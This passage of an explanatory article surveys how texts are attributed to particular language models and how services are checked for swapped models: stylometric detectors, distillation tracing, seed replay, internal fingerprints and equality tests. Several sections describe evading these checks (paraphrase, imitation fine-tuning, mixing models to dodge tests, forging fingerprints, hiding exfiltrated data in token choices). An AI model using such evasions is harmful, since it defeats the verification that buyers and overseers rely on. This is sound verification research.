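The explanations also don't reliably show how a detector reached its answer. A model can name the right lab and then list plausible features that it didn't actually use. Agreement between the detectors reduces this concern, but they may all have been trained on the same online discussions of how chatbots write.

Some of the traits are easily lost. Fable 5.2 attributed one story to Gemini 3 Flash with 40% confidence, mainly because of aphoristic endings and a mixture of curly and straight apostrophes, but a word processor can change apostrophes automatically. Apostrophe style also varies by genre. Wikipedia's guide lists Gemini as typically using straight marks, while the mixture was most distinctive in Gemini's stories.

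### If all chatbots sound alike, how can a detector tell them apart?

Several studies have found that models' writing is becoming more alike. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models give very similar answers to open-ended questions. According to Desai and colleagues, other researchers have found that models' stories converge on similar narratives and that the leading models share a dense style that people find hard to read.

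This is consistent with the detectors' success, because two models can be much more alike than two people are and still differ in small, consistent ways. Pupils of the Palmer method all learned the same letter forms, but handwriting examiners could still tell many of them apart.

Small differences also add up over a long text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each token of a text by model A is on average 1.05 times as probable under A as under B, and that the tokens count as independent evidence. A reader would hardly notice a difference of this size in any one sentence, but the likelihood ratio is 1.05^20, or about 2.7, after 20 tokens and about 17,000 after 200.

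Convergence still makes attribution harder. It reduces the advantage per token, so an examiner needs a longer text to reach the same ratio. It also makes older comparison samples misleading, since a new version of one family may have become more similar in style to earlier versions of another. ATLAS tends to attribute new Gemini texts to Claude, as we would expect if this were happening, though that does not prove it.

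### Length, genre and the list of candidates

All the results above depend on the texts the researchers chose. In real disputes, tokens are not independent and the stand-ins for secret models are imperfect, so the ratio will grow more slowly with length than in the example. A reply of one or two sentences will rarely be enough to identify its source.

Neither study measured how accuracy on models' texts changes with length. Desai and colleagues also asked the detectors to name human authors, and for those they did measure the effect of length. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words. These results are evidence that accuracy rises with length, but the percentages can't be applied to chatbots, because each group had only about 30 stories and a human author's subject matter can give away more than a model's.

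Genre hardly affected ATLAS in MAABench, but other methods can be much more sensitive to it. Ko and colleagues also used OpenTuringBench, a collection of texts from seven small open-weight models. When trained on news and tested on essays, ATLAS classified 95.7% of texts correctly. The accuracy of Sun and colleagues' classifier fell from 89.9% on news to 41.1% on essays.

When a model had revised and continued human writing, ATLAS's accuracy on texts from the same collection fell to 41.9%. That is well above the 14% expected from guessing among seven models, but it means ATLAS was wrong more often than right. Many disputed essays and letters are probably mixtures of this kind.

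The list of candidates also has a large effect on accuracy. In closed attribution, the examiner chooses from a fixed list, which makes the task easier but guarantees a wrong answer if the true source is missing. Desai and colleagues showed both effects with 2,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2020. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the reviewer for 55% of them without a list and 76% with a public list of 3,672 reviewers. But about 16% of the reviews were by people who had kept their names off the list, and the prompt still told Fable 5.2 to choose from it.

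ATLAS has the same weakness, since it assigns every text to one of its five families. A version trained on only GPT, Claude and Gemini offers a partial remedy: it can reject all three families if none of its three adapted copies of Qwen predicts a text better than the original Qwen does. It rejected 68% of the texts from Falcon3 and 75% of those from Granite 3.0, two models with no reported connection to those families.

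This result did not extend to more widely used models. For seven recent releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers, ATLAS rejected at most 0.4% of the texts, so it attributed nearly all of them to a family that had not written them. Some of these models may have learned from the outputs of others. An adapted copy of Qwen may also predict their texts better than the original does simply because only the copy has seen recent chatbot prose. Whatever the reason, the option to answer "none of these" did not prevent false attributions for the models most likely to be missing from a list of candidates.

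In open attribution, the detector may name any source instead of choosing from a fixed list, but it can still name only models it knows about. Fable 5.2 scored 35% on the other eight labs, which suggests how much this limit matters.

### When the rival is a person

Style is much stronger evidence that some model wrote a text than that a specific model did. In a separate test, Desai and colleagues gave Gemini 4 Carbon 9,687 English texts written by people, and it wrongly labeled one as AI prose. It recognized 97% of texts that a model had both planned and written. The likelihood ratio in favor of a model is therefore about 0.97 / 0.0001, or 9,700. Because the false positive rate is based on a single error, the true ratio could easily be several times smaller.

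The ratio was also lower on newer material. Pangram, a commercial detector, had classified 812 recent news articles as human, but Gemini 4 Carbon labeled 0.5% of them as AI prose. If all of these labels were wrong, the ratio would be about 190. Nobody could check who wrote the articles, so some may have come from a model.

Style can provide strong evidence that a chatbot wrote the disputed student essay, but much weaker evidence about which version wrote it. The school may only need to know that a chatbot was used, while a developer accused of producing an offensive paragraph needs to know whose model wrote it.

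### What many samples add

A buyer who suspects that a seller has swapped in a cheaper model can collect thousands of replies, run a classifier on each, and take the most common answer. This removes random errors but not systematic ones. ATLAS attributed more than half of the new Gemini texts in new domains to Claude, so a majority vote over 1,000 such texts would almost certainly be wrong. Stern's three handwriting experts had the same problem, because whatever misled one of them was likely to mislead the others.

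In *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) compare the whole set of replies with fresh output from the suspect model, so they don't rely on old samples. Their method applies distribution testing, a branch of statistics used to test whether a set of samples came from a given random source. Their program, Anubis, draws as many texts from the suspect model as there are in the disputed set, then estimates the probability of every text in both sets under that model.

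Next, Anubis groups the texts by probability. Each group covers a factor of two, so one holds texts with probabilities between 1/8 and 1/4, the next holds those between 1/16 and 1/8, and so on. If the disputed set has far more improbable texts than the fresh set, it probably came from another source. A second check counts how often the same text appears in both sets within each group. This can reveal a different source that produces the same mix of probable and improbable texts. Anubis accepts the suspect model as the source only if both checks pass.

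Canonne and colleagues tested Anubis on short computer programs. Three small models each wrote 2,000 answers to each of 164 programming problems, and the researchers mixed answers from different models in known proportions. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing, Anubis scored above 0.9 at distinguishing sets with at least 90% of their answers from the suspect model from sets with at most 10% to 30%. It still worked fairly well with 1,000 answers.

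The method would be harder to use on prose. A model may produce identical code twice for a simple problem, but two long replies almost never match word for word, so the second check would have nothing to count. Anubis also needs the probabilities the suspect model assigns to each token. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but a company that sells access to a secret model may not reveal them.

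A cautious seller could exploit the gap between 30% and 90%. If the genuine model answers 70% of requests and a cheaper one answers the rest, the responses fall between the two cases that Anubis is built to distinguish, and the test's result is not guaranteed. The test also uses a thousand samples, which a dispute over one paragraph can't provide.

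## Can one model's style be inherited or imitated by another?

A match in handwriting identifies a writer only if nobody else writes that way, and Kujau had taught himself to write like Hitler. Language models acquire each other's style much more easily, usually through distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer may only want the teacher's skill at mathematics or programming, but the student tends to acquire some of the teacher's style too.

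### How a student learns its teacher's habits

The developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more probable. If the teacher answered prompt x with the tokens y_1 to y_n, training tries to reduce

loss = −(1/n) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where p is the student's probability for each token. Every token has the same weight in this sum, so a stock phrase at the start of a solution matters as much as an equally long piece of the mathematics.

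*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) counted such phrases in 200 math answers from each of several teacher models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 70B put numbered "Step" headings in all of them. But a developer can easily keep these habits out of the student's training data by telling the teacher to answer in a special format.

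Habits of sentence structure are harder to notice. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace each word with its part of speech, so that "the old violin cracked" and "a small boat sank" both become article, adjective, noun, verb. Their program, SCOUT, counts sequences of three to five of these labels in the student's answers and in each possible teacher's answers. It ignores the 15% of patterns that vary least between the teachers.

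A teacher with a very ordinary style will look close to almost any student. SCOUT corrects for this by asking whether the student is closer to teacher T than the other candidates are:

Z = (student's distance from T − other candidates' average distance from T) / σ

Here σ measures how much the other candidates' distances vary. SCOUT selects the teacher with the lowest Z, or none if the runner-up's Z is about as low.

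Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had trained these models further, ten of them without any more answers from R1. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve, whether the prompts were math problems or ordinary conversation. It did not identify R1 as the teacher of the two original models before distillation. This suggests that R1's habits survived later training, at least for this one teacher and students built on two small Qwen models.

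### Texts that detectors give to the wrong lab

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, and another Chinese developer, Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 in August. In the tests without a list of candidates, Desai and colleagues found that the three strongest detectors each attributed at least 89% of both models' texts to Claude. Fable 5.2 attributed 93% of texts from Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.5 to the company, and 77% of those from K2.6, but none from K3.

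A detector might label a text "Claude" only because it doesn't recognize a new model and defaults to a famous one. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases in which detectors attributed open-weight models' texts to Claude, since the detectors' explanations included few of Claude's distinctive traits. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors identified the same dry wit in these two models' texts as in Claude's, and found it much less often in texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models.

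The researchers also measured style without using a language model. They counted the 150 most common words and 16 features such as dashes and sentence length, then calculated the average difference between each pair of models. Two random halves of one model's texts differed by about 0.2. K3 and GLM-5.3 were each within 0.24 of their nearest neighbor, a Claude model, while earlier models from the same labs were at least 0.27 from their nearest neighbors. Among all the models outside the big three labs, detectors more often attributed to Claude those that were closer to Claude than to GPT by this measure, a pattern that fallback alone would not produce.

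Part of the resemblance may come from a dense style that recent models from several labs share. When Desai and colleagues adjusted for six measures of density, K3's shift toward Claude shrank to 48% of its original size and GLM-5.3's to 71%. Both models were still nearest to a Claude model.

### Students with known teachers

Ko and colleagues had a firmer test, because they used students whose makers had named the teacher. The version of ATLAS trained on GPT, Claude and Gemini picked the right family for most texts from all six:

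| Model before distillation | Teacher's family | Texts that ATLAS gave to that family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT | 87.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude | 92.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini | 63.3% |

The two students built on Qwen3-8B are the most informative because they started from the same model. ATLAS mostly attributed one to GPT and the other to Gemini, so it must have been responding to something they learned afterward.

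Ko and colleagues then tested ATLAS on models with no publicly established teacher. It attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts and 84.7% of GLM-5.2's to Claude, and 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to GPT. These shares are as high as those for the known students. Results for other models were less clear, with MiniMax-M3's texts split between GPT and Claude, and DeepSeek-V3.2's among all three families.

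### Kimi K2.6 and the missing candidate

ATLAS attributed 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, yet Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 77% of its texts from the same model.

The texts were different, and Fable 5.2's were much longer, but the more important difference is which answers each system could give. ATLAS could choose only GPT, Claude or Gemini. Its answer means that K2.6 writes more like Claude than like GPT or Gemini, which can be true even if K2.6 also has habits that Claude lacks. Fable 5.2 could answer "Moonshot" and had apparently seen enough of Moonshot's writing to do so.

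An examiner with only the ATLAS result might easily read "most like Claude" as "from Claude", especially since ATLAS rejected all three families for just 0.1% of K2.6's texts.

Removing the list helps only if the detector can recognize the true source. Opus 5.5 named Moonshot for 29% of K2.6's texts, and Gemini 4 Argon did so for 8%. Fable 5.2, also without a list, never named the correct lab for K3's texts.

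### How much is the answer "Claude" worth?

Suppose that a detector says "Claude" for 98% of Claude's texts and 89% of K3's. If the dispute is between those two models, the likelihood ratio in favor of Claude is

0.98 / 0.89 ≈ 1.1

Someone who began with even odds should end with odds of 1.1 to 1, a probability of about 52%, so the detector's answer provides almost no evidence.

The answer "Anthropic" from Fable 5.2 is strong evidence if the other candidate is Gemini, because Fable 5.2 named Google for all 374 texts from Google's models. But across the texts of all 34 models, its answer "Anthropic" was right about 51% of the time.

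This is a problem for a buyer who suspects a swapped model, since K3's weights are public and a dishonest seller could run it in place of Claude. Testing many replies would help a little. Out of 100 replies, the detector should label about 2 as something other than Claude if the seller is honest, and about 11 if the seller is using K3. But 89% is the lowest figure among the three detectors for K3 and GLM-5.3, so the real gap may be smaller. The buyer's prompts could also change both rates.

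### Is resemblance evidence of distillation?

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The Chinese government rejected the claim and insisted that China's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Researchers quoted by Shen (2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*) cited a lack of evidence, and some pointed to the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3.

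Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Xia wrote that Moonshot would therefore have had to distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days, which would deserve a Guinness record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

The argument from release dates uses the same reasoning as the violin label. If K3 had come out before anyone could use Fable 5, it could not have learned from Fable 5. But Desai and colleagues date Fable 5 to June 9 and K3 to July 16, which leaves 37 days in which K3 could have been trained on Fable 5's answers. A developer can add another model's answers near the end of training, without starting a new model. The dates therefore make the accusation harder to believe but don't refute it.

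Later reports repeated the accusation in more detail. Desai and colleagues cite a September advisory in which US security agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Fable 5. They also cite Anthropic's reports of two campaigns to extract Claude's outputs, one by Moonshot between May and July and a 17-day one by Zhipu in June and July. Anthropic can see which accounts query Claude, so its records could be much better evidence than style, although it is also the company making the complaint.

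Elon Musk testified in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and the detectors attribute most texts by xAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT.

To judge how much a resemblance to Claude adds to the evidence of distillation, an examiner needs to know how often models that were never distilled from Claude resemble it anyway. That rate is unknown, though results from the six student models suggest that distillation often produces a resemblance. ATLAS also attributed most of the texts from four recent Korean models to GPT, and nobody has established that any of those models was distilled from GPT. If none was, resemblance to GPT is common among new models and is weak evidence of distillation.

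One innocent explanation is that developers train on web pages, which now contain a lot of chatbot text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the text in a quality-filtered sample of the web from August 2026 was AI-generated. A model could learn Claude's habits from pages that people wrote with Claude, even if its developer never prompted Claude.

Distillation can also leave little trace in ordinary prose. Anthropic reported that Alibaba had distilled Claude into its Qwen models from 3.5 through 3.7, on a larger scale than any other lab, but Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of the texts from Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. If the report is right, Alibaba may mainly have wanted Claude's answers on code or other technical tasks. So a developer may have distilled another model even if their prose shows no resemblance, and a resemblance is consistent with distillation but doesn't prove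 it.

### Imitation on purpose

Someone who wants to blame Claude for a text could fine-tune an open-weight model on Claude's answers. The makers of the six student models did this kind of fine-tuning openly. It can work well against ATLAS, which attributed 92.9% of the most successful Claude student's texts to Claude.

Imitation by prompt takes fewer resources. Desai and colleagues tested it, but with people as the targets. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum, and then tried to name the user from each comment. Of the 166 users whom it both rated as familiar and had identified from their real comments, it correctly named 45% from at least one imitation. It named none of the 149 users whom it had neither rated as familiar nor identified.

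The forger and the examiner in this test were the same model, so a different examiner might not have accepted the imitations. The test is also weak evidence of how well one model can imitate another. Copying a lab's style might be easier, since every frequent user has seen examples and Desai and colleagues have published detailed profiles. A forger could ask for dry wit, spaced dashes and a quiet ending, but would find it harder to specify how often Claude uses each common word.

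### Paraphrase and editing

A person who wants to hide a text's source can have another model reword it. Desai and colleagues tested this on human-written text too, telling Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the style but keep the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon identified the writers of about 41% of a set of private peer reviews before the rewording and about 15% after it. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, probably because a paper's subject reveals its authors.

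A chatbot's text usually has fewer such clues in its content, so paraphrase may hide a model better than it hides a person. How well it does so depends largely on who rewrites the text. When the seven small models in OpenTuringBench each reworded their own texts, ATLAS still attributed 98.8% of the reworded texts to the right model. A different model would add features of its own style, and an examiner might then correctly identify the model that rewrote the text but mistake it for the author.

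Mixtures of human and machine writing are even harder to attribute, as ATLAS's 41.9% accuracy on them suggested. Even detecting whether a model was involved, a simpler task, becomes difficult. Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of texts that a model had planned and written, but 81% of those in which a model had written or polished a person's ideas. In one set, the polishing changed a median of only 2% of the words, and it is debatable whether such texts "came from" a model at all.

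When a person completely rewrites a model's text, almost none of the model's prose style remains. For one dataset, people retold 50 stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon correctly classified the prose of all 50 as human, but Fable 5.2 still identified the ideas as a model's in 98% of them. That could matter to a school that forbids students to get their arguments from a chatbot, but it doesn't show which chatbot they used.

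### People who write like chatbots

In May 2026 readers accused a writer of using AI for a story in the magazine Granta. Granta asked Claude whether AI had written the story, and many people mocked the magazine for asking. An inquiry cleared the writer, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize.

Some people may also have picked up habits from the chatbots they use every day. Desai and colleagues' figures are weak evidence of this. Opus 5.5 wrongly labeled 0.1% of older English texts by people as AI prose, but it labeled 3.4% of recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human the same way. Perhaps more journalists now write like chatbots, but a model may have written some of those articles, or Opus 5.5 may do worse on recent news.

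The average false-positive rate among human writers may be the wrong denominator for a particular student's likelihood ratio. If a detector catches 97% of AI prose and flags 1 in 10,000 human texts, but would flag 1 in 20 of this student's own essays, the likelihood ratio is about 19 rather than 9,700. The best comparison samples are therefore recent essays that the student wrote under supervision. Comparison with essays from before the student started using chatbots could make an honest change of style look like cheating.

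### Why a model's own word is weak evidence

Asking a model its name is the simplest test, but a dishonest seller can defeat it. A model generates "I am Claude" like any other sentence, from its training and the text in its context. If the seller puts the name in a cheaper model's system prompt, that model will give the same answer as the genuine one, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.

A student model may give its teacher's name without any dishonesty, because it may have learned the name from the teacher's answers or from web pages that quoted the teacher. A wrong name may therefore suggest where some of the training text came from. But a careful developer can delete the teacher's name from that text and leave the style alone, so a correct name proves little.

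Asking a model whether it wrote a passage is no better, unless it can look up a record. Opus 5.5 attributed 84% of its own texts to Anthropic but never named Opus 5.5 as the exact source. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attributed none of its own texts to DeepSeek.

### The contaminated comparison sample

Hilton mistook Kujau's handwriting for Hitler's because Kujau had also forged the samples Hilton used for comparison. Someone collecting "Claude" texts could make the same mistake by buying them from a reseller that secretly runs K3. A classifier trained on that collection would learn to label K3's habits as Claude's, and would then wrongly attribute the reseller's other texts to Claude.

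Kujau's bad comparison samples produced a false match, but a bad sample can also hide a real connection, an effect Jang and colleagues measured. They tested an earlier program, DistillDetect, which looks for a student model's teacher by comparing the student's current token probabilities with those of a version from before the distillation. On math problems, it detected R1's influence in all twelve descendants. When the researchers gave it a version that had already learned from R1, it detected that influence in only three, because both versions now shared R1's traits.

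A more important difference from the diaries is that texts from Claude and K3 can look alike even when every label is correct. Hilton's problem was falsely labeled samples, and genuine ones would have solved it. Cleaner samples would not raise the ratio of 1.1 if the two models' styles really are that similar.

Rendell eventually caught Kujau by comparing capital letters one at a time. A classifier trained on labeled texts from both Claude and K3 might find similarly small differences. Desai and colleagues' detectors had no such samples to train on. K3's text is almost as close to a Claude model's as two samples from the same model are to each other, measured by counts of common words and punctuation.

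## Can the suspect model be re-run to test the claim?

Hitler was dead when Stern bought the diaries, so examiners could not get a new sample of his handwriting. When the alleged author is a language model, an examiner can often run it again on the same prompt, as many times as the budget allows. If the examiner gets access directly from the developer, each new text is also a comparison sample of known origin, which Hilton badly needed when he examined the diaries.

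How much a re-run can prove depends on the tester's access to the model. A member of the public can only send prompts and read the answers. Some people can also see the probabilities the model used to generate each answer. Someone with the weights and a full record of the conversation can repeat each sampling step of the generation.

### Repeating the prompt

If the examiner enters the alleged prompt into the public service and gets a different answer, that is almost no evidence that the model didn't write the disputed text, because sampling would nearly always produce a different answer even if it had. The new answers are still useful for comparing style, since they share the disputed text's subject and format.

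Sometimes, though, a model gives the same long answer repeatedly. In late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss found that the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a document describing Claude's character and values. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) gives its length as 14,000 tokens. Weiss knew the model might be making the document up, but when he regenerated one response ten times, he found only one difference, a dropped parenthetical.

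Repetition like this is strong evidence that a model has learned a text, if the software picks tokens at random. An invented passage would contain many places where two wordings were about equally probable. With 100 such places, two runs would agree at all of them about once in 10^30 attempts. But if the software always picks the most probable token, even an invented passage will come out nearly the same every time, so runs after the first add almost no evidence.

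WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) quotes Weiss as saying that the text was "too stable to be pure inference", meaning the model probably wasn't inventing it each time. The text was also "too lossy to be runtime injection", so the service probably wasn't inserting it into each conversation, where the model could have copied it exactly. That left training as the likely source.

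Repeating the extraction could not show who wrote the document or whether Anthropic had meant Claude to learn it, because a model can also memorize text from the web. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had trained Claude on a real document, and added that the extracted versions were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate. Further repetition might never have exposed such errors, since a model that has learned a sentence wrongly tends to repeat the error.

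In January 2026 Anthropic published the full document, now called a constitution, which has over 35,000 tokens (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Even the published version is an imperfect comparison sample for the text that Weiss recovered, because Anthropic was still revising the document when Askell confirmed it.

A memorized text is also poor evidence of who produced a particular copy. For example, many models and many people can reproduce the Gettysburg Address from memory.

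### Scoring the text with the model's own probabilities

An examiner who can see token probabilities doesn't have to wait for a match. ATLAS compares adapted copies of Qwen, but this examiner can compare the probabilities that the suspect itself, model X, and a rival, model Y, give to each token. The likelihood ratio is

LR = Π_t [ p_X(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) / p_Y(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)) ]

where x is the prompt and y_t is the token at position t. Suppose that the tokens of a 100-token text have an average probability (strictly, a geometric mean) of 0.50 under X and 0.45 under Y. The ratio is then (0.50 / 0.45)^100, or about 38,000 in favor of X.

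The difficulty is x, because the person who presents a disputed text often can't or won't supply the prompt. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, show how to handle a prompt with one unknown token. They average the text's probability over every token v that could fill the gap, giving more weight to the tokens that fit the rest of the prompt:

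P(y | prompt with a gap) = Σ_v P(y | prompt with v in the gap) × P(v | rest of the prompt)

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a prompt with one missing token has 128,256 possible versions, and a prompt with two missing tokens has more than 16 billion. If the whole prompt is missing, nobody can count the possibilities, so the examiner has to guess.

A wrong guess at the prompt can reverse the result. Suppose X wrote the text, but with the guessed prompt the averages fall to 0.40 under X and 0.42 under Y. The ratio then favors Y by about 130 to 1. If the real prompt was an instruction to repeat a paragraph word for word, the text would be highly probable under both models and the true ratio would be close to 1.

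The system prompt is usually missing too. Many current models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities of the visible tokens depend on it. Shilpika and colleagues note that these probabilities are easy to obtain when someone runs a model locally, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's service.

### Replaying the random draws

An examiner who has the weights, the full prompt, the settings and the seed can check the random draws. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for software that uses Gumbel-max sampling, as most modern systems do.

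In this method, the seed determines a random number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, at every step. The software turns each u into a noise value, g = −ln(−ln u), and adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability. The token with the highest total wins. Noise of this particular shape makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires, so the method is equivalent to an ordinary random draw. (A setting called temperature multiplies the noise. In the example below it is 1.)

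Here are two steps of a replay with invented numbers, starting from "The violin was made in":

| Step | Token | Probability | Log-probability | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cremona | 50% | −0.693 | 0.100 | −0.593 |
| 1 | Italy | 20% | −1.609 | 1.450 | **−0.159** |
| 1 | the | 10% | −2.303 | 0.600 | −1.703 |
| 2 | (period) | 60% | −0.511 | −0.300 | −0.811 |
| 2 | by | 25% | −1.386 | 0.580 | **−0.806** |
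| 2 | (comma) | 15% | −1.897 | −0.200 | −2.097 |

In the first step, "Italy" wins although "Cremona" was more probable, because the seed gave "Italy" a large noise value. Anyone who runs the same model with the same prompt and seed should get "Italy" too. In the second step, "by" beats the period by only 0.005.

That near-tie could go the other way on a different machine. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model does an enormous number of additions for each token, and their order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. If rounding moved the period from 60.0% to 60.2% and "by" from 25.0% to 24.8%, the model would pick the period.

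If a re-run produces even one different token, the model has a different sentence to continue, and the rest of the text could be completely different. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran the same input through Qwen-3-235B 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different outputs.

In DiFR, the examiner therefore runs the model over the whole disputed text at once instead of letting it write freely. At each position, the software works out which token the model should have picked, given the tokens that actually precede it. If two tokens were nearly tied and the re-run favors the other one, this causes one mismatch and doesn't affect later positions.

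The score at each position is the winning token's total minus the total of the token in the text. If the text has a period where "by" should have won, the score is 0.005, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "Cremona" where "Italy" should have won, the score is 0.43. When the researchers generated text with Llama 3.1 8B on one type of chip and checked it on another, about 99.9% of tokens scored 0.12 or less.

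### How often does a replay go wrong?

Replay can distinguish one conversation from another with the same model, which comparing style cannot do. An unrelated seed picks each token of the disputed text with the probability the model gives that token, so the chance that it reproduces the whole text is the product of those probabilities. For the 200-token passage discussed earlier, that was about 1 in 10^60, so a matching seed is very strong evidence.

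In the refund dispute, the customer could re-run the model to show that the bank's chat made the promise in that conversation, if someone has kept the prompt and the seed. The record would have to predate the dispute, because a person who can choose the seed afterward can search for one that produces the disputed reply. A short reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would take about a thousand tries to find, on average.

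Real text is more predictable than that 200-token passage. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of three small open-weight models, the right seed reproduced 97% to almost 100% of tokens when the same software ran on different chips. But the wrong seed still reproduced 76% to 85%, because at most positions one token was almost certain to be chosen whatever the seed.

The researchers then measured how many tokens they needed to detect various departures from the advertised setup. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing:

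| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits | Working memory stored in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A hundred tokens, or a short paragraph, were enough to detect a wrong seed. Reliably detecting quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, took a few hundred. But the researchers drew these tokens at random from a large pool. A hundred consecutive tokens from a single text may be less informative, especially if the text is a list or a standard legal notice.

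*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same check to a security problem. A thief could smuggle secret data out of a company by hiding it in the token choices of ordinary-looking replies, but those tokens would often differ from the ones the seed should have produced.

An outside examiner can't do any of this for Claude or GPT, because their weights are secret. The developer would have to run the test, even if it is a party to the dispute. Cryptographers have designed methods that would let a developer prove what a model computed without revealing its weights, but they are far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one such system would need about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and 18 days to check it.

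### Fingerprints from inside the model

TOPLOC itself uses fewer computing resources. While the model generates a text, the server saves a compressed record of the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer, once every 32 tokens. An examiner with the weights can later run the text through the model and compare the numbers with the record, without needing the seed.

Ong and colleagues reported no errors in tests across several models, two types of chip and different software versions. When the server used the stated model and prompt, at most 28 of the 128 numbers differed substantially. When it had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, even a short one to praise tacos, at least 67 did. The method can therefore check the prompt as well as the model. The researchers expect it to have more trouble detecting slight changes to a prompt or a little extra training.

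These fingerprints prove that the model processed a text, but not that it chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider can write any text, run the model over it and save valid fingerprints. Replaying the generation from its seed exposes this forgery, because a text that somebody else wrote will contain many tokens that the model would not have picked with that seed.

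### Does a service run the model it advertises?

A buyer who suspects that a service has swapped out the advertised model only needs to find out whether the service's answers as a whole match that model's, and doesn't need to trace any particular text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The buyer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (or the same character, if the service returns only text). The test statistic is

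D = S_service + S_trusted − 2 × S_mixed

where S_service is the average count for two answers from the service, S_trusted is the average for two from the trusted copy, and S_mixed is the average for one of each. If these are 14, 12 and 10, then D is 6. The buyer next shuffles the labels "service" and "trusted" at random many times and recalculates D. If both sources run the same model, the labels are meaningless, and the real D should look like the shuffled ones.

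This test needs no token probabilities, unlike Canonne and colleagues' Anubis. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it detected quantized or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Swaps of one model for another were easier to detect. The test caught about three in four swaps between Llama models and every other swap.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. A failure shows only that the outputs differ from those of Meta's published weights. The provider may have quantized the model or changed a sampling setting. But one company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, so a buyer could reasonably object even if nobody had swapped the model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test. The paper discloses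 this and states that Together had no advance access to the results.)

Karvonen and colleagues found similar ambiguity when they checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They asked for the most probable token at every step, so they needed no seed. Three providers diverged noticeably from the reference, but two of them used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could also pass this check by running the proper model only for requests with this unusual setting.

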